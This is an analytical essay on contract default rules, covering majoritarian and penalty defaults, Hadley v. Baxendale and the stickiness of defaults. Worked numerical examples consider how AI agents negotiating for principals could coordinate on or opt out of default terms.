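Suppose a lawmaker must choose one untailored default. A pair that the default suits bears no cost. Any other pair either pays to opt out or lives with the wrong term, whichever is cheaper. The average cost of the default per pair is therefore

share of pairs it does not suit × min(opting-out cost, loss from the wrong term).

In a hypothetical population, 70 percent of pairs prefer term X and lose 2 under term Y. The other 30 percent prefer Y and lose 9 under X.

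| Default | Pairs it does not suit | Their loss from it | Cost per pair if opting out costs 5 | Cost per pair if opting out costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 9 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Y | 70% | 2 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |

When opting out costs 5, the minority's term, Y, is the better default. Under Y, the majority would accept a loss of 2, whereas under X the minority would opt out at a cost of 5 to avoid a loss of 9. Y remains the better default as long as opting out costs more than about 4.67. Below that figure, X is better.

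Small changes can reverse the ranking. If opting out cost the minority 4.5 instead of 5, default X would cost 1.35 per pair and beat Y. The legal scholar Ian Ayres describes a simple model he built with Gertner in which the best rule also depends on subtle differences in the parties' costs of contracting.

Schwartz and Scott reach a similar result by adding up benefits. In their example, two-thirds of the pairs in an industry gain 100 each from one termination clause, and the other third gain 220 each from another. If no pair gains from the clause it doesn't prefer, and none opts out, the majority's clause produces a total gain of 200 for every three pairs, while the minority's produces 220. To choose correctly, a lawmaker would need to know the size of each group, what each gains or loses under either clause, and what opting out would cost. Schwartz and Scott doubt that the professors and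 lawyers who draft uniform laws could often learn this, and the answers would change over time.

When parties can opt out, the task is easier than their model suggests. In one variation, the minority gains 175 from its own clause, loses 50 under the majority's, and can opt out for 30. Schwartz and Scott add the 30 to the 175 and conclude that the minority's clause should be the default. But a pair that opts out still gets the 175, so the wrong default costs it only 30. By the formula above, the majority's clause costs 10 per pair. The minority's clause costs 20 if the majority can also opt out for 30, so the majority's clause is the better default.

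More generally, if opting out costs every pair the same and is cheaper than keeping the wrong term, the majority's term is always the better default. The lawmaker then needs to know only which term most pairs prefer, which is much easier to learn than how strongly they prefer it.

### When drafting becomes cheap

AI agents could make express terms much cheaper to write. With an opting-out cost of 0.1, the majority's term is the better default in the example, but choosing the wrong default would cost the average pair only 0.04. Cheaper drafting therefore makes the majoritarian rule more reliable but less important. Agents could also write clauses for unlikely events that no firm would pay a lawyer to consider, which weakens Craswell's first reason for the rule.

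The formula, however, assumes that both members of a pair want the same term and only have to write it down. In the original remedy game, drafting costs nothing, yet two agents with no common way to choose get only 4.8 between them on average, compared with 10 if they match. A default that both follow is therefore worth 5.2 to the pair. Cheaper drafting weakens the cost-saving case for defaults but not the case for using them to select an equilibrium.

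The argument for tailoring is also weaker when agents can easily draft their own terms. At an opting-out cost of 0.1, a perfectly tailored default would save the average pair only 0.03 compared with default X. If a pair loses 10 when a deal fails, as in the remedy game, tailoring would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a mismatch by more than 0.3 percentage points. The numbers are arbitrary, but agents that can easily draft around a default have more to gain from one they can both predict than from one that fits them closely.

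Copying common practice also helps equilibrium selection, because agents that have seen many contracts may already expect the common term. In the remedy game, the supplier's agent should give way if the probability that the buyer's agent names lost profits is above 0.6. If 70 percent of buyers' agents are known to name that term, that alone is enough. If only 55 percent do, the supplier's agent should still insist, unless making the term the legal default makes the buyer's agent more likely to name it. When the conflict is sharper, with payoffs of 10 and 1, even a practice that 90 percent follow would fall just short of the threshold. A term that a bare majority prefers may therefore keep contracting costs lowest and still be a weak focal point.

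### Terms that only divide the gains

The hypothetical bargain depends on the parties' ability to compensate each other through the price, but sometimes the contract leaves the price open. A higher price helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer, so every price at which both would still deal produces the same total gain. The same is often true of the date of payment. Ben-Shahar (2009) argues in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* that on such purely distributive matters, the parties have no joint will for a court to copy.

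This objection matters for equilibrium selection. In the original remedy game, both remedies are worth 10 in total, so maximizing the total gives no reason to choose one over the other. Majoritarian theory gives its clearest answers when one term is best for the pair and the parties only have to identify it. It helps much less when agents hold out for different terms of equal total value, which is when they most need a default. Ben-Shahar observes that negotiations are hardest on purely distributive issues because the prospect of a larger surplus "cannot provide a focal point for agreement."

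In the Ohio case *Oglebay Norton v. Armco* (1990), a court had to choose a price that no calculation of efficiency could have selected. Two companies had a long-term contract for shipping iron ore, and the formula that set the price stopped working. The court found that any rate between $5.00 and $7.44 per ton was reasonable. It chose a rate within that range for past seasons and ordered the companies to negotiate rates for later seasons, with a mediator if necessary.

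A majoritarian court would typically supply a price near the middle of what similar parties agree on. Ben-Shahar would instead fill the gap with the term that the parties' relative bargaining power would have produced. That term would be midrange if their power were equal and would otherwise favor the stronger party. For example, a few carmakers buy parts from many competing suppliers, and their contracts often leave open the price of spare parts for later repairs. Ben-Shahar would give most of the profit on those parts to the carmaker, because negotiation would have done the same. Nissan's contract in fact obliged suppliers to sell spare parts for fifteen years at the price negotiated for production.

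Without defending this as fair, Ben-Shahar argues that a default in favor of the weaker party would achieve nothing, since the stronger party would insist on an express term instead, and both would bear the cost of writing it. Judge Richard Posner reasoned similarly in a 1992 dispute over a cookie franchise, writing that if courts made franchises harder to cancel, franchisors would charge franchisees more for them.

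#### Whether a default can help the weaker party

Defaults can sometimes redistribute value between parties. In *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts*, Hitzig and Niswonger (2022) model two parties who bargain without cost and can make side payments. The default applies if they fail to agree, and this fallback effect mainly influences how they divide the surplus. Bargaining power determines only how they share any joint gain from changing the default terms.

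When the missing term is a price, changing it creates no joint gain for the parties to divide according to their bargaining power. If the ore contract still bound both companies and the default price were $7.00, the carrier would have no reason to accept less, however strong its customer was.

Ben-Shahar's claim is more convincing before the parties sign, because the default is not yet their fallback. Even then, experiments that McAdams cites suggest that the default can affect how the parties divide the gains. A default is most likely to redistribute those gains when a gap in the contract appears after signing and neither side expected it.

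Hitzig and Niswonger also reach nearly the opposite recommendation. They consider a government that values both total welfare and equality between a firm and a worker. In an example where the firm can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, the best default favors the worker. Their defaults include policies such as public health insurance, which a worker has even without a contract, so the result does not apply directly to courts filling gaps in contracts. But it does show that unequal power can be a reason to set a default against the stronger party.

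#### Whether agents could predict who is stronger

For equilibrium selection, the more serious weakness of Ben-Shahar's rule is that the agents may not know what it requires. Bargaining power depends on each side's alternatives, patience and tolerance for risk. An agent may know its own principal's but has to guess the other's. Suppose the default in the remedy game were the remedy that the stronger party prefers. If each agent believed its own principal to be stronger, both would insist and the deal would fail, just as it might with no default at all.

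Ben-Shahar acknowledges that courts would face similar difficulties. A strong party may not want to prove its strength, because admitting to a monopoly risks antitrust trouble. A gap in the contract can also mislead courts, since a party that is strong overall may have left that point open because it couldn't get its way. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, rejects the approach and tells courts to apply "community standards of fairness and policy" instead of modeling the bargaining process.

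The rule is more predictable in some settings:

- In a market with many buyers and sellers, each side's power depends on its alternatives, so the rule leads to the market price. The majoritarian rule leads there too.
- The contract itself may reveal who was stronger. In *Interpetrol v. Kaiser Aluminum* (1983), a seller had obtained a broad excuse for nondelivery from its buyer, while the seller's own supplier had obtained no such excuse from the seller. The supplier defaulted, and the court let the seller keep its claim against the supplier, citing the seller's "superior negotiating position." Two agents could draw that inference from the documents.
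- A fixed rule can sometimes follow power without anyone having to measure it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, either party may end a sales contract of indefinite length. Ben-Shahar points out that this mostly helps the party with other partners to turn to, who is usually the stronger one.

Outside such settings, a midrange term is less connected to what the particular parties would have agreed on, but agents can identify it more easily if data on similar contracts are public. Two agents that need to choose the same term would usually do better with the midrange one.

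### Defaults that work in every trade

Schwartz and Scott doubt more broadly that public lawmakers can supply many useful defaults for business contracts. Most terms that firms want depend on the trade or the particular deal, and an economy contains too many trades for a drafting committee to study. Only a few rules work well almost everywhere. One is the market damages rule, which sets compensation at the difference between the contract price and the market price. English courts formalized it in 1826, and it is still in use.

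Schwartz and Scott think courts found majoritarian defaults by a kind of trial and error. A court fills a gap in a contract for auto parts, and later courts try the same rule on contracts for copper pipe and other goods. If firms in some industry dislike the rule, they write different terms into their contracts, which then leave no gap for courts to fill. From the 1930s, for instance, manufacturers routinely disclaimed liability for some losses under the implied warranty of merchantability, and then began to disclaim the warranty itself. A rule that remains in wide use has therefore passed what Schwartz and Scott call an acceptability constraint, meaning that many parties prefer it to the alternatives. This inference assumes that firms opt out of rules they dislike, which they often fail to do.

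Drafting committees chose standards such as "reasonable" notice. Schwartz and Scott consider this a mistake. Parties could write "reasonable" themselves at almost no cost, so the law saves them almost nothing, and the vague term makes a later dispute more expensive.

Agents could easily predict the result of the market damages rule wherever there is a published price. If the contract price is $100 and the market price at delivery is $120, a buyer whose seller fails to deliver gets $20. A standard such as "reasonable notice" gives them no such figure. So the defaults that Schwartz and Scott approve of are largely the ones that would help agents coordinate.

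Their pessimism about other rules matters less here, because they judge a default by whether it maximizes gains across all the parties it covers. To solve a selection problem, a default only has to identify a term that both sides prefer to no deal. A thirty-day notice period might be ideal for very few trades but still settle a disagreement between two agents, and they could replace it whenever they both preferred another term.

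### Autonomy as the criterion

Dagan and Heller (2025), in *The Autonomy Default Paradigm in Contract Law*, argue that a default is justified if it enhances people's autonomy, meaning their ability to determine the course of their own lives. Some defaults empower people to pursue their plans. Others protect a person's future self from being bound too tightly, or protect a party that becomes vulnerable during the contract, for example because it must perform first.

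The theory supports majoritarian defaults for contracts between sophisticated firms of roughly equal standing that simply want to make money. It departs from them for most contracts of ordinary life, such as those for jobs and homes, where Dagan and Heller would accept some loss of efficiency. In *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), they explain that opting out should be easy for defaults that follow majority preferences and generally harder for those that protect someone.

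Two agents representing large firms could predict the outcome as well as they could under the majoritarian theory. Cases in between are less certain. In a contract between a large retailer and a small workshop, for example, the agents would first have to agree on whether the parties are equal enough for the commercial approach to apply. A legislature could remove much of this uncertainty by defining the protected group in advance, for instance as consumers. The agents would then need to know only whether a principal belongs to that group, and would not have to apply the theory of autonomy themselves.

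### A fair starting point for the parties' own talks

In *Democratic Defaults* (2026), Stone supports majoritarian terms for a different reason. Stone argues that the parties to a contract have the moral authority to decide together what is just between them, and that a court should avoid deciding it for them. When a gap in the contract leads to a dispute, the typical term gives the parties a fair and neutral baseline for discussion, and a tolerable result if they cannot agree.

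Stone doesn't require a default to maximize anything, so the calculation that troubles Schwartz and Scott isn't needed. Stone's argument is also closer to equilibrium selection than the cost-saving argument is, because Stone values a default for what it contributes to a negotiation. For goods sold in a competitive market, Stone would fill a missing price with the market price, which two agents could look up.

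The results are harder to predict when one side dominates the market. Stone wants courts to be cautious about using the market price in that case, because it may reflect the powerful side's interests, but gives no formula for correcting it. Ben-Shahar would accept a price tilted this way as evidence of the bargain the parties would have struck.

Stone thinks courts should often refuse to enforce an agreement if no neutral term exists. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), an employer had promised an employee a "fair share" of the profits, and New York's highest court declined to work out what that meant. Stone approves, because nothing suggested that the employee would have agreed to work without the share. Stone also approves of enforcing the agreement in the ore-shipping case, because the companies had invested heavily in their relationship and clearly meant to continue it at some reasonable price.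 To predict a court's decision, the agents would have to judge how much the missing term mattered to each principal.

A firm rule of non-enforcement would be easier to predict, but it would not help the agents choose a term before signing. Agents who fail to match in the remedy game get nothing, and an unenforceable contract would leave them in much the same position. The rule can still give them a reason to settle the term expressly, so many economists describe it as a penalty that encourages parties to write more complete contracts. Stone instead sees it as a neutral point from which the parties can start again.

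## Penalty defaults, which push parties to disclose information

Lawmakers can also set a default that they expect parties to reject. In the 1989 article that named majoritarian defaults, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed that the law should sometimes fill a gap with a term that at least one party dislikes. They called such a rule a penalty default. It is meant to make the party that dislikes the term speak up to escape it, and so give the other side, or a court, information that it would otherwise lack.

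One of their examples is a contract for the sale of goods that names no quantity. American courts will fill in a missing price, but they generally refuse to enforce a contract with no quantity. The default quantity is in effect zero, which no buyer and seller who bothered to make a contract could have wanted. The explanation is that the parties can fill this gap far more easily than a court, which can look up a market price but would struggle to work out how many tons a particular buyer needed. Adler (1999) notes in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* that such a rule penalizes both sides, which discourages them from leaving the work to publicly subsidized courts.

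Other penalty defaults target only the better-informed party. Craswell imagines a buyer who believes the law provides large damages for breach and a seller who knows it provides small ones, so the buyer may take out too little insurance. If large damages were the default, a seller who wanted to pay less would have to write a lower figure into the contract, where the buyer would see it. AI agents need this disclosure less than people do, because they can look up the law. The best-known penalty default concerns what the other party stands to lose, which agents can't look up.

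### Hadley v. Baxendale and a shipping market

In the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), the owners of a mill hired a carrier to take their broken crankshaft to engineers, who needed it as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, which kept the mill idle for longer, and the owners sued for lost profits. The court rejected the claim and limited damages to losses that arise in the usual course of things and losses that both parties could reasonably have contemplated when they made the contract. Common-law courts have followed the rule ever since, as Bebchuk and Shavell (1991) note in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*. A customer with unusually high stakes can still get full protection by telling the carrier in advance and having it accept the larger liability.

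A hypothetical shipping market illustrates the economic argument for the rule. Each shipment has a 10 percent chance of delay. If a delay occurs, 80 percent of shippers lose 10 and the other 20 percent lose 100, so the average loss per shipment is 1 for a low-loss shipper and 10 for a high-loss one. The carrier can prevent delay by taking special care, which costs 6. Special care is therefore worth buying only for high-loss shippers.

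Suppose first that the default is full damages. The carrier can't tell the shippers apart, and its average liability per shipment is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Special care for everyone would cost 6, so the carrier takes ordinary care and adds 2.8 to every price. A high-loss shipper has no reason to reveal its type, because it pays 2.8 for compensation worth 10, and the carrier would charge it 6 if it did.

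Now suppose the law caps damages at 10 unless the shipper disclosed a larger loss before signing. The carrier's average liability to any silent shipper is 1, so it adds 1 to the price. A high-loss shipper that stays silent pays this 1 and also bears the other 90 of its loss whenever a delay occurs, which averages 9. Silence therefore costs it 10 in total, while disclosing gets it special care for 6.

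| | Cost to a low-loss shipper | Cost to a high-loss shipper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages, everyone silent | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Cap of 10, high-loss shippers silent | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Cap of 10, high-loss shippers disclose | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |

The average cost falls from 2.8 to 2.0 because the shipments that warrant special care get it. But high-loss shippers pay more than under full damages because the cap ends their subsidy from low-loss shippers.

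The result depends on several assumptions. Carriers compete, so prices just cover costs, and carriers know how common each type of shipper is. Everyone cares only about average costs, and disclosure is free. The carrier must be able to give special care to one shipment without giving it to all. Craswell points out that some businesses operate on too large a scale to adjust to individual customers. If the carrier were one of them, disclosure might change prices, but the average cost would stay at 2.8. Low-loss shippers must also accept the full-damages default even though they overpay by 1.8.

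### Pooling and separating equilibria

In the example, full damages led to what economists call a pooling equilibrium, in which both types of shipper act alike, so the carrier learns nothing and offers everyone the same deal. The cap led to a separating equilibrium, in which the two types act differently and the carrier can infer a shipper's type from what it does.

Full damages can also lead to separation if low-loss shippers opt out. A low-loss shipper could offer to accept a cap of 10 in return for a lower price, and would then pay 1 plus the cost of opting out. It gains if opting out costs less than 1.8. Craswell explains that the default determines which group has a reason to disclose information.

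If opting out costs between 1.8 and 5, however, both equilibria are possible under full damages. If everyone is silent, silence costs 2.8 and a low-loss shipper does best to stay silent. But if the other low-loss shippers all opt out, the carrier will treat any silent shipper as high-loss and charge it 6, so a low-loss shipper does best to opt out too. The law's default doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs.

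The cap of 10 removes this uncertainty. A high-loss shipper gains 9 in protection by disclosing and pays 5 more, so it does best to disclose at any cost below 4, whatever other shippers do. Schwartz and Scott give the general condition: the gain in compensation must exceed the increase in price plus the cost of opting out. (Their matching condition for low-loss shippers puts the cost of opting out on the wrong side, so that dearer opting out would make these shippers more likely to opt out.)

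A penalty default therefore selects an equilibrium through the fallback effect, by making silence so unattractive to some parties that pooling is no longer stable. Unlike a focal point, which works if the parties adopt it, a penalty default works if the parties it targets replace it with other terms.

This limits what a penalty default can do for two agents that want different terms. In the remedy game, each agent already has a strong incentive to name a remedy, because the deal fails unless both name the same one. A harsh default would add to that incentive without indicating which remedy to name. Similarly, the rule on missing quantities forces a buyer and a seller to write down a number but doesn't help them choose between 500 tons and 800.

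Disclosure can still make a later choice easier. Agents that know each other's stakes can tell which game they are playing and which term has the higher total value, and a majoritarian or focal default can then coordinate them on one equilibrium.

### Why informed parties may still stay silent

Jason Scott Johnston argued in 1990 that a party with private information may conceal it to protect its bargaining position, even if the default penalizes silence. The shipping example excluded this possibility by assuming that carriers compete. A carrier with market power could infer that a shipper with 100 at stake would pay more for reliable service, and raise its profit margin. Disclosure saves the high-loss shipper 4 under the cap, so if the carrier responds by adding 5 to its margin, the shipper is better off staying silent and bearing the risk.

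One reply is that the objection applies only where the carrier has market power, since otherwise a rival could undercut the higher price. Another is that the law could reverse the default and make the carrier liable for full damages. Only shippers with little at stake would then have a reason to disclose their stakes, and doing so should not lead a powerful carrier to charge them more. But four times as many shippers would have to opt out. Schwartz and Scott otherwise recommend defaults that make the smaller group disclose, but they consider the effects of penalty defaults in imperfectly competitive markets poorly understood.

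#### Silence in a competitive market

Adler argues that high-loss parties may conceal their type even if carriers compete and opting out is free. In the shipping example, every delay costs every shipper at least 10, so a silent shipper costs the carrier the same whichever type it is. In reality, losses vary, and many delays do an ordinary customer no harm. A high-loss party is then more likely to claim any compensation at all, and asking for extra protection reveals this as well as its high losses.

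Suppose the cap is 50. High-loss shippers lose 80 in every delay, while low-loss shippers lose 50 in one delay out of ten and nothing in the others. If everyone is silent, the carrier charges its average liability, which is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. A high-loss shipper pays 1.4 and bears an average of 3 in uncompensated losses, for a total of 4.4. It stays silent because disclosure would cost it 6, even though special care would prevent an average loss of 8. If low-loss shippers instead lost 50 in every delay, the price would be 5 and silence would cost the high-loss shipper 8, so it would disclose.

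The pool may also break up only partly. Suppose the cap in the original example were 55 instead of 10. If all the high-loss shippers disclosed, silence would cost one of them only 5.5, so some would stop disclosing. If none disclosed, silence would cost 6.4, so some would start. Disclosure and silence both cost 6 when exactly half disclose. Because the shippers are identical, nothing determines which half should disclose. This leaves them with a selection problem much like hawk-dove, and Adler doubts that parties would reliably reach this kind of equilibrium.

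A penalty default can do harm if parties will pool anyway. Suppose 60 percent of the shippers in the original example were high-loss. Under full damages, the carrier's average liability without special care would be 6.4, so it would take special care of every shipment for 6. If the law capped damages at 10 and everyone stayed silent, the carrier would have no reason to take that care, and the average cost would be 6.4 instead of 6.

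Adler also considers a default that pays every victim of a breach the same fixed sum, the average loss of a low-loss party. High-loss parties would then have no reason to conceal their losses, because nobody could collect more than anyone else by staying silent. But customers the delay had not harmed would also collect, and some might invent a breach to get the money.

In *Hadley Reprise*, a reply to critics, Adler agreed that penalty defaults can separate parties efficiently, perhaps in a broad range of circumstances, but maintained that the range is narrower than scholars had thought.

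#### Whether private contracts could do the same job

The economist Eric Maskin proposed a way for carriers to obtain the information without a penalty default. As Schwartz and Scott describe it, carriers keep full damages in their contracts but offer a slightly lower price to any customer that discloses its potential loss. Customers are fully protected whether or not they disclose it, so they all do so to get the discount.

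Maskin's solution requires customers to tell the truth, but a high-loss shipper entitled to full damages would lose nothing by announcing a loss of 10. Schwartz and Scott also ask whether the scheme would still work if credible announcements were costly. Competition creates a further difficulty because low-loss shippers still subsidize the others at a common price of slightly less than 2.8. A rival could offer the low-loss shippers a contract with a cap of 10 for a price of 1. If they could switch easily, the first carrier would be left with customers that cost it 6 each.

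### Whether contract law contains any penalty defaults

Eric Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine." The rule in *Hadley* is weak evidence against him, because 80 percent of shippers in the shipping example prefer the cap, and a lawmaker who copied the majority's choice would adopt it too. The rule on missing quantities is better evidence for penalty defaults, since hardly anyone who makes a contract wants it to be void.

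Ayres's reply, *Ya-Huh* (2006), argues that penalty defaults exist and should exist. According to Schwartz and Scott, Ayres counts any rule that induces parties to reveal private information as a penalty default. They say he begins with a Wisconsin statute that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans, so that a lender that wants to charge more has to say so. They object that a party reveals something whenever it opts out of a default, so this definition would erase the difference between penalty defaults and ordinary ones. They would reserve the term for rules that induce parties to disclose information that lets them perform the contract more efficiently.

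Their narrower test is more useful here because it depends on a rule's effects rather than its makers' intentions. The *Hadley* rule passes the test in the shipping example, where disclosure changes the care a shipment gets, even if the judges did not intend this. But Schwartz and Scott doubt that lawmakers could design such rules deliberately. They object to majoritarian defaults on the ground that lawmakers lack the necessary information, and the same objection applies here. Lawmakers would also have to predict how each type of shipper would respond to a given default.

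Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, argues that at least one penalty default exists, the rule that courts read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. In insurance, that party is nearly always the insurer. In *Adrian Associates v. National Surety* (1982), a policy excluded damage from "water below the surface of the ground," and the water had come from an underground main. A Texas court found it unclear whether the exclusion covered water from artificial sources and ruled for the policyholder. It held that a policyholder's reading of an exclusion prevails unless it is unreasonable, even if the insurer's reading is better. An insurer can avoid this penalty by writing a clearer clause.

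Boardman thinks the rule works badly. Policyholders are hard to inform, so they may learn nothing from a clearer clause. Insurers have little reason to rewrite their policies if the penalty falls equally on all their competitors and customers ultimately pay for it. Her argument is a reason not to assume that a penalty will produce useful disclosure. However, an AI agent that reads every clause for its principal would be easier to inform than the policyholders she describes.

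### When AI agents can opt out and disclose cheaply

AI agents could reduce the cost of opting out to almost nothing, which would make the choice of default matter less in a competitive market, as it does for majoritarian defaults. Suppose opting out costs 0.1 in the original example. Under the cap of 10, high-loss shippers opt out by disclosing, and the average cost is 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.02. Under full damages, low-loss shippers opt out, and the average cost is 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.08. The two types of shipper separate under either default, and the average cost is only 0.06 lower under the cap.

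The best cap may also depend on communication costs. Oren Bar-Gill's *Quantifying Foreseeability* (Florida State University Law Review, Volume 33, Number 3, 2006) models competing sellers and many types of buyer. In this model, when communication costs are low, the best cap is well above the average buyer's loss. In the shipping example, the cap could also exceed the average loss from a delay, which is 28. If disclosure is free, any cap below 50 gives every high-loss shipper a reason to disclose.

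#### What the agents would need to disclose

Law can also regulate how parties opt out, as Ayres discusses in *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012). For AI agents, a rule might specify a standard field in an order, such as "loss if delivery is late." Both agents would then know what counts as disclosure, and neither could later claim that a remark in a long exchange of messages had given notice.

The carrier would not have to verify the declared figure if that figure also capped what the shipper could recover. A high-loss shipper that declared 10 would be no better off than if it had stayed silent, and a low-loss shipper that declared 100 would pay 6 instead of 1. Each shipper therefore has an interest in declaring its loss honestly, as long as carriers compete.

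Structured disclosure could make Johnston's problem worse, because a carrier's agent can store every declaration and use it to set prices later. A yes-or-no field would reduce this risk. Special care costs 6 and the chance of delay is 10 percent, so the carrier only needs to know whether the loss exceeds 60 to choose the right level of care. That answer reveals less than an exact figure about how much the shipper would pay.

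A similar rule could make agents reveal whom they represent. When an agent makes a contract without mentioning its principal, the undisclosed principal is liable. Adler quotes a textbook that explains this liability as a way to force the principal "to come out into the open." Otherwise, everyone who deals with an agent would have to investigate whether it is acting for somebody else. Firms that receive offers from unfamiliar AI agents also face the question of whether those agents are acting for somebody else.

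#### Private limits

A shipper's agent may hold two confidential figures, the loss from a delay and the highest price its principal would pay. Revealing the loss can benefit both sides because the carrier can then take better care of the shipment, whereas revealing the highest price only helps the carrier claim a larger share of the gains. A penalty default gives the agent a reason to reveal the loss but not the highest price, so the agent has to treat them differently. An agent with a general instruction to keep its principal's information private might withhold both figures, and one that answers every question helpfully might reveal both.

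The effect of a penalty default depends on whether agents respond to the incentive it creates. Let *r* be the share of high-loss shippers' agents that disclose under the cap of 10, and *s* the share that disclose under full damages, where staying silent would be better for their principals. The average cost is 2.8 − 0.8*r* under the cap and 2.8 − 0.8*s* under full damages, so the cap lowers the average cost by 0.8(*r* − *s*).

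If the agents always disclose, *r* and *s* are both 1, and the cap makes no difference because high-loss shippers pay 6 and low-loss shippers pay 1 under either default. If they never disclose, the cap saves nothing and raises the cost to each high-loss shipper from 2.8 to 10. An experiment that measured only how often agents reveal a private figure could not show whether the penalty default caused them to disclose or they would have disclosed anyway. It would have to give the same agents the same figures under both defaults and compare how often they disclose.

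## Why people and firms leave defaults in place

Penalty defaults and the trial-and-error argument for long-lived defaults both depend on parties opting out of rules they dislike, but parties often leave such rules in place. Legal scholars call a default sticky if it tends to stay in place even when another term would suit the parties better. The test for stickiness is whether the same parties would have ended up with the same term if the law had started from the opposite one. The default's presence in a contract isn't enough to show stickiness, because it may be the best term for those parties.

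People and firms keep default terms because a better term costs money to devise, because they become attached to what the law already gives them, and because an unusual request can look suspicious. A standard term may also be valuable mainly because everyone else uses it. AI agents that draft cheaply would remove the expense of devising a better term, but not the benefit of using the same term as everyone else.

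### The cost of a better term

Typing a clause is easy, but working out what it should say may not be. Schwartz and Scott (2021), in *Obsolescence*, give an example in which a seller can spend 25 to make a product more valuable to the buyer. The deal produces an average net gain of 32.5 if the seller invests and 22.5 if it doesn't. The law's default price no longer gives the seller a reason to invest. A simple contract that splits the product's value equally doesn't either, because the seller would bear the whole cost and get only half of the extra value.

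A rough solution that ties the price to the result would raise the joint gain to at most about 30.8, before drafting costs. An ideal clause would raise it to 32.5, so it is worth designing only if it costs no more than 1.7 extra. Other firms could copy the clause for free, while the pair that paid for it would risk a court misreading the new language.

Lawmakers can also make opting out expensive on purpose. Schwartz and Scott treat the difference between default and mandatory rules as one of degree, since parties can often get around a mandatory rule at some expense. For example, courts refuse to enforce clauses that penalize a breach, but a contract can achieve much the same result by letting one side cancel for a fee.

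Even firms with expensive lawyers leave gaps in their contracts that they could easily fill. In *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, Nyarko (2021) found no evidence that lawyers negotiate over whether to include clauses on resolving disputes, or that law firms revise their templates when the advantages and disadvantages of leaving the gap change. A trade-press summary, *Julian Nyarko* (Future of Sourcing), attributes these persistent gaps to outside lawyers' heavy reliance on templates, which carry gaps from old contracts into new ones.

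According to *An Economic Analysis of Sandbagging Default Rules*, the parties to a company takeover also often don't specify whether a buyer that knew before closing that a warranty was false can still claim compensation for it, so state law decides.

### Attachment to the default

People tend to value a thing more once they have it. This endowment effect may not extend to default rules, because neither side has the benefit of a rule until the other signs a contract that leaves the rule in place. Korobkin (1998), in *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, calls such benefits "illusory endowments." If negotiators recognize that they don't have the benefit yet, the default shouldn't affect how much they value a term.

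The first experiment on the question found little effect. In *A Coasean Experiment on Contract Presumptions*, Schwab (1988) had students negotiate a labor contract on behalf of a union and an employer. One issue was whether management could move work to its nonunion plants. Each student had a sheet showing how many points each outcome was worth, and the points counted toward a class participation grade. In half of the negotiations, the union would gain 300 points from a clause against relocation and management would gain 200 from keeping it out. In the other half, management had more at stake. Within each group, half of the negotiators learned that management could relocate work unless the contract said otherwise, and half learned that it could not unless the contract allowed it.

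If the default doesn't matter, the side with 300 points at stake should get its way under either rule and make concessions on other terms. Korobkin reports that 57.4 percent of the contracts included a relocation clause when the default favored relocation, compared with 51.9 percent when it didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but the percentages and the test statistic imply only 54 negotiations under each default, so the true effect could be more than 20 percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that defaults make no difference.

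Korobkin also thought the point sheets might have hidden an effect. A student who knows that a clause is worth exactly 300 points has no reason to value it more because it happens to be the default. Real negotiators rarely know what a clause will be worth.

To restore that uncertainty, Korobkin asked 151 first-year law students at the University of Illinois to advise NextDay, an imaginary overnight delivery company, on a contract with a firm that sold gifts by catalog. In one scenario, NextDay wanted to pay only for foreseeable losses from late or lost packages, and the customer wanted compensation for all losses. The company's accountants were 95 percent confident that full liability would cost between $0 and $10 extra per package. Another scenario concerned whether NextDay would be excused for failing to deliver when unforeseen events made delivery impossible or impractical.

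Some students read that the law already gave NextDay the favorable term, and they named the lowest payment it should accept to give the term up. Others read that the law provided the opposite term, and they named the most NextDay should pay for the favorable one.

| Term that favors NextDay | Lowest acceptable payment if the term is the default | Highest payment if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for foreseeable losses only | $6.96 per package | $4.46 per package |
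| Excuse for impossibility | $302,000 | $78,000 |

Both differences were highly significant, although each group had only 22 to 28 students. The contract would earn NextDay a profit of about $400,000 a year, so students who started with the excuse valued it at about three-quarters of a year's profit, while those who didn't valued it at about a fifth.

Korobkin then calculated how often the two sides would reach a deal if the customer's lawyers showed the same attachment to the default. He matched every student in one group with every student in the other. The highest offer would meet the lowest demand in 30 percent of pairs in the liability scenario and 22 percent in the impossibility scenario. If the default had no influence, about half of the pairs should reach a deal.

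In a third scenario, students said which rule on lawyers' fees NextDay should prefer, with no money changing hands. When the default made each side pay its own fees, 59 percent preferred that rule, compared with 28 percent when the default made the loser pay both sides' fees and 65 percent when there was no default. Korobkin reports a significant effect, but the test treats the 65 percent as an exact benchmark even though it came from 17 students. Comparing the two groups that had opposite defaults gives a result just short of significance, so this scenario is much weaker evidence than the price scenarios.

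Drafting costs can't explain the results, because the parties were already negotiating and either answer took the same effort. Risk aversion can't explain them either, because it would have raised both the payments students demanded and those they offered. The customer's request for more protection revealed nothing, since any shipper would want it. Korobkin attributes the effect largely to fear of regret. People expect to feel worse about a bad result if they changed the term that led to it. *Switching the Default Rule* (Sunstein, 2002) found a similar attachment to defaults in a survey of law students about vacation time.

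The participants in Korobkin's experiments were students giving advice about someone else's money, and nobody bargained. Korobkin's findings are still compatible with Schwab's, because a default may have little influence when negotiators know exactly what each term is worth and more when they have to judge its value themselves. A principal could give an AI agent exact values for every term or let the agent estimate them, but letting it estimate leaves more room for a bias toward the default.

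This attachment weakens the case for penalty defaults. A party that comes to value a term because the law supplies it may keep the term even when lawmakers expected the party to reject it. Korobkin concludes that majoritarian defaults become more desirable, since more parties will keep whatever terms the law provides.
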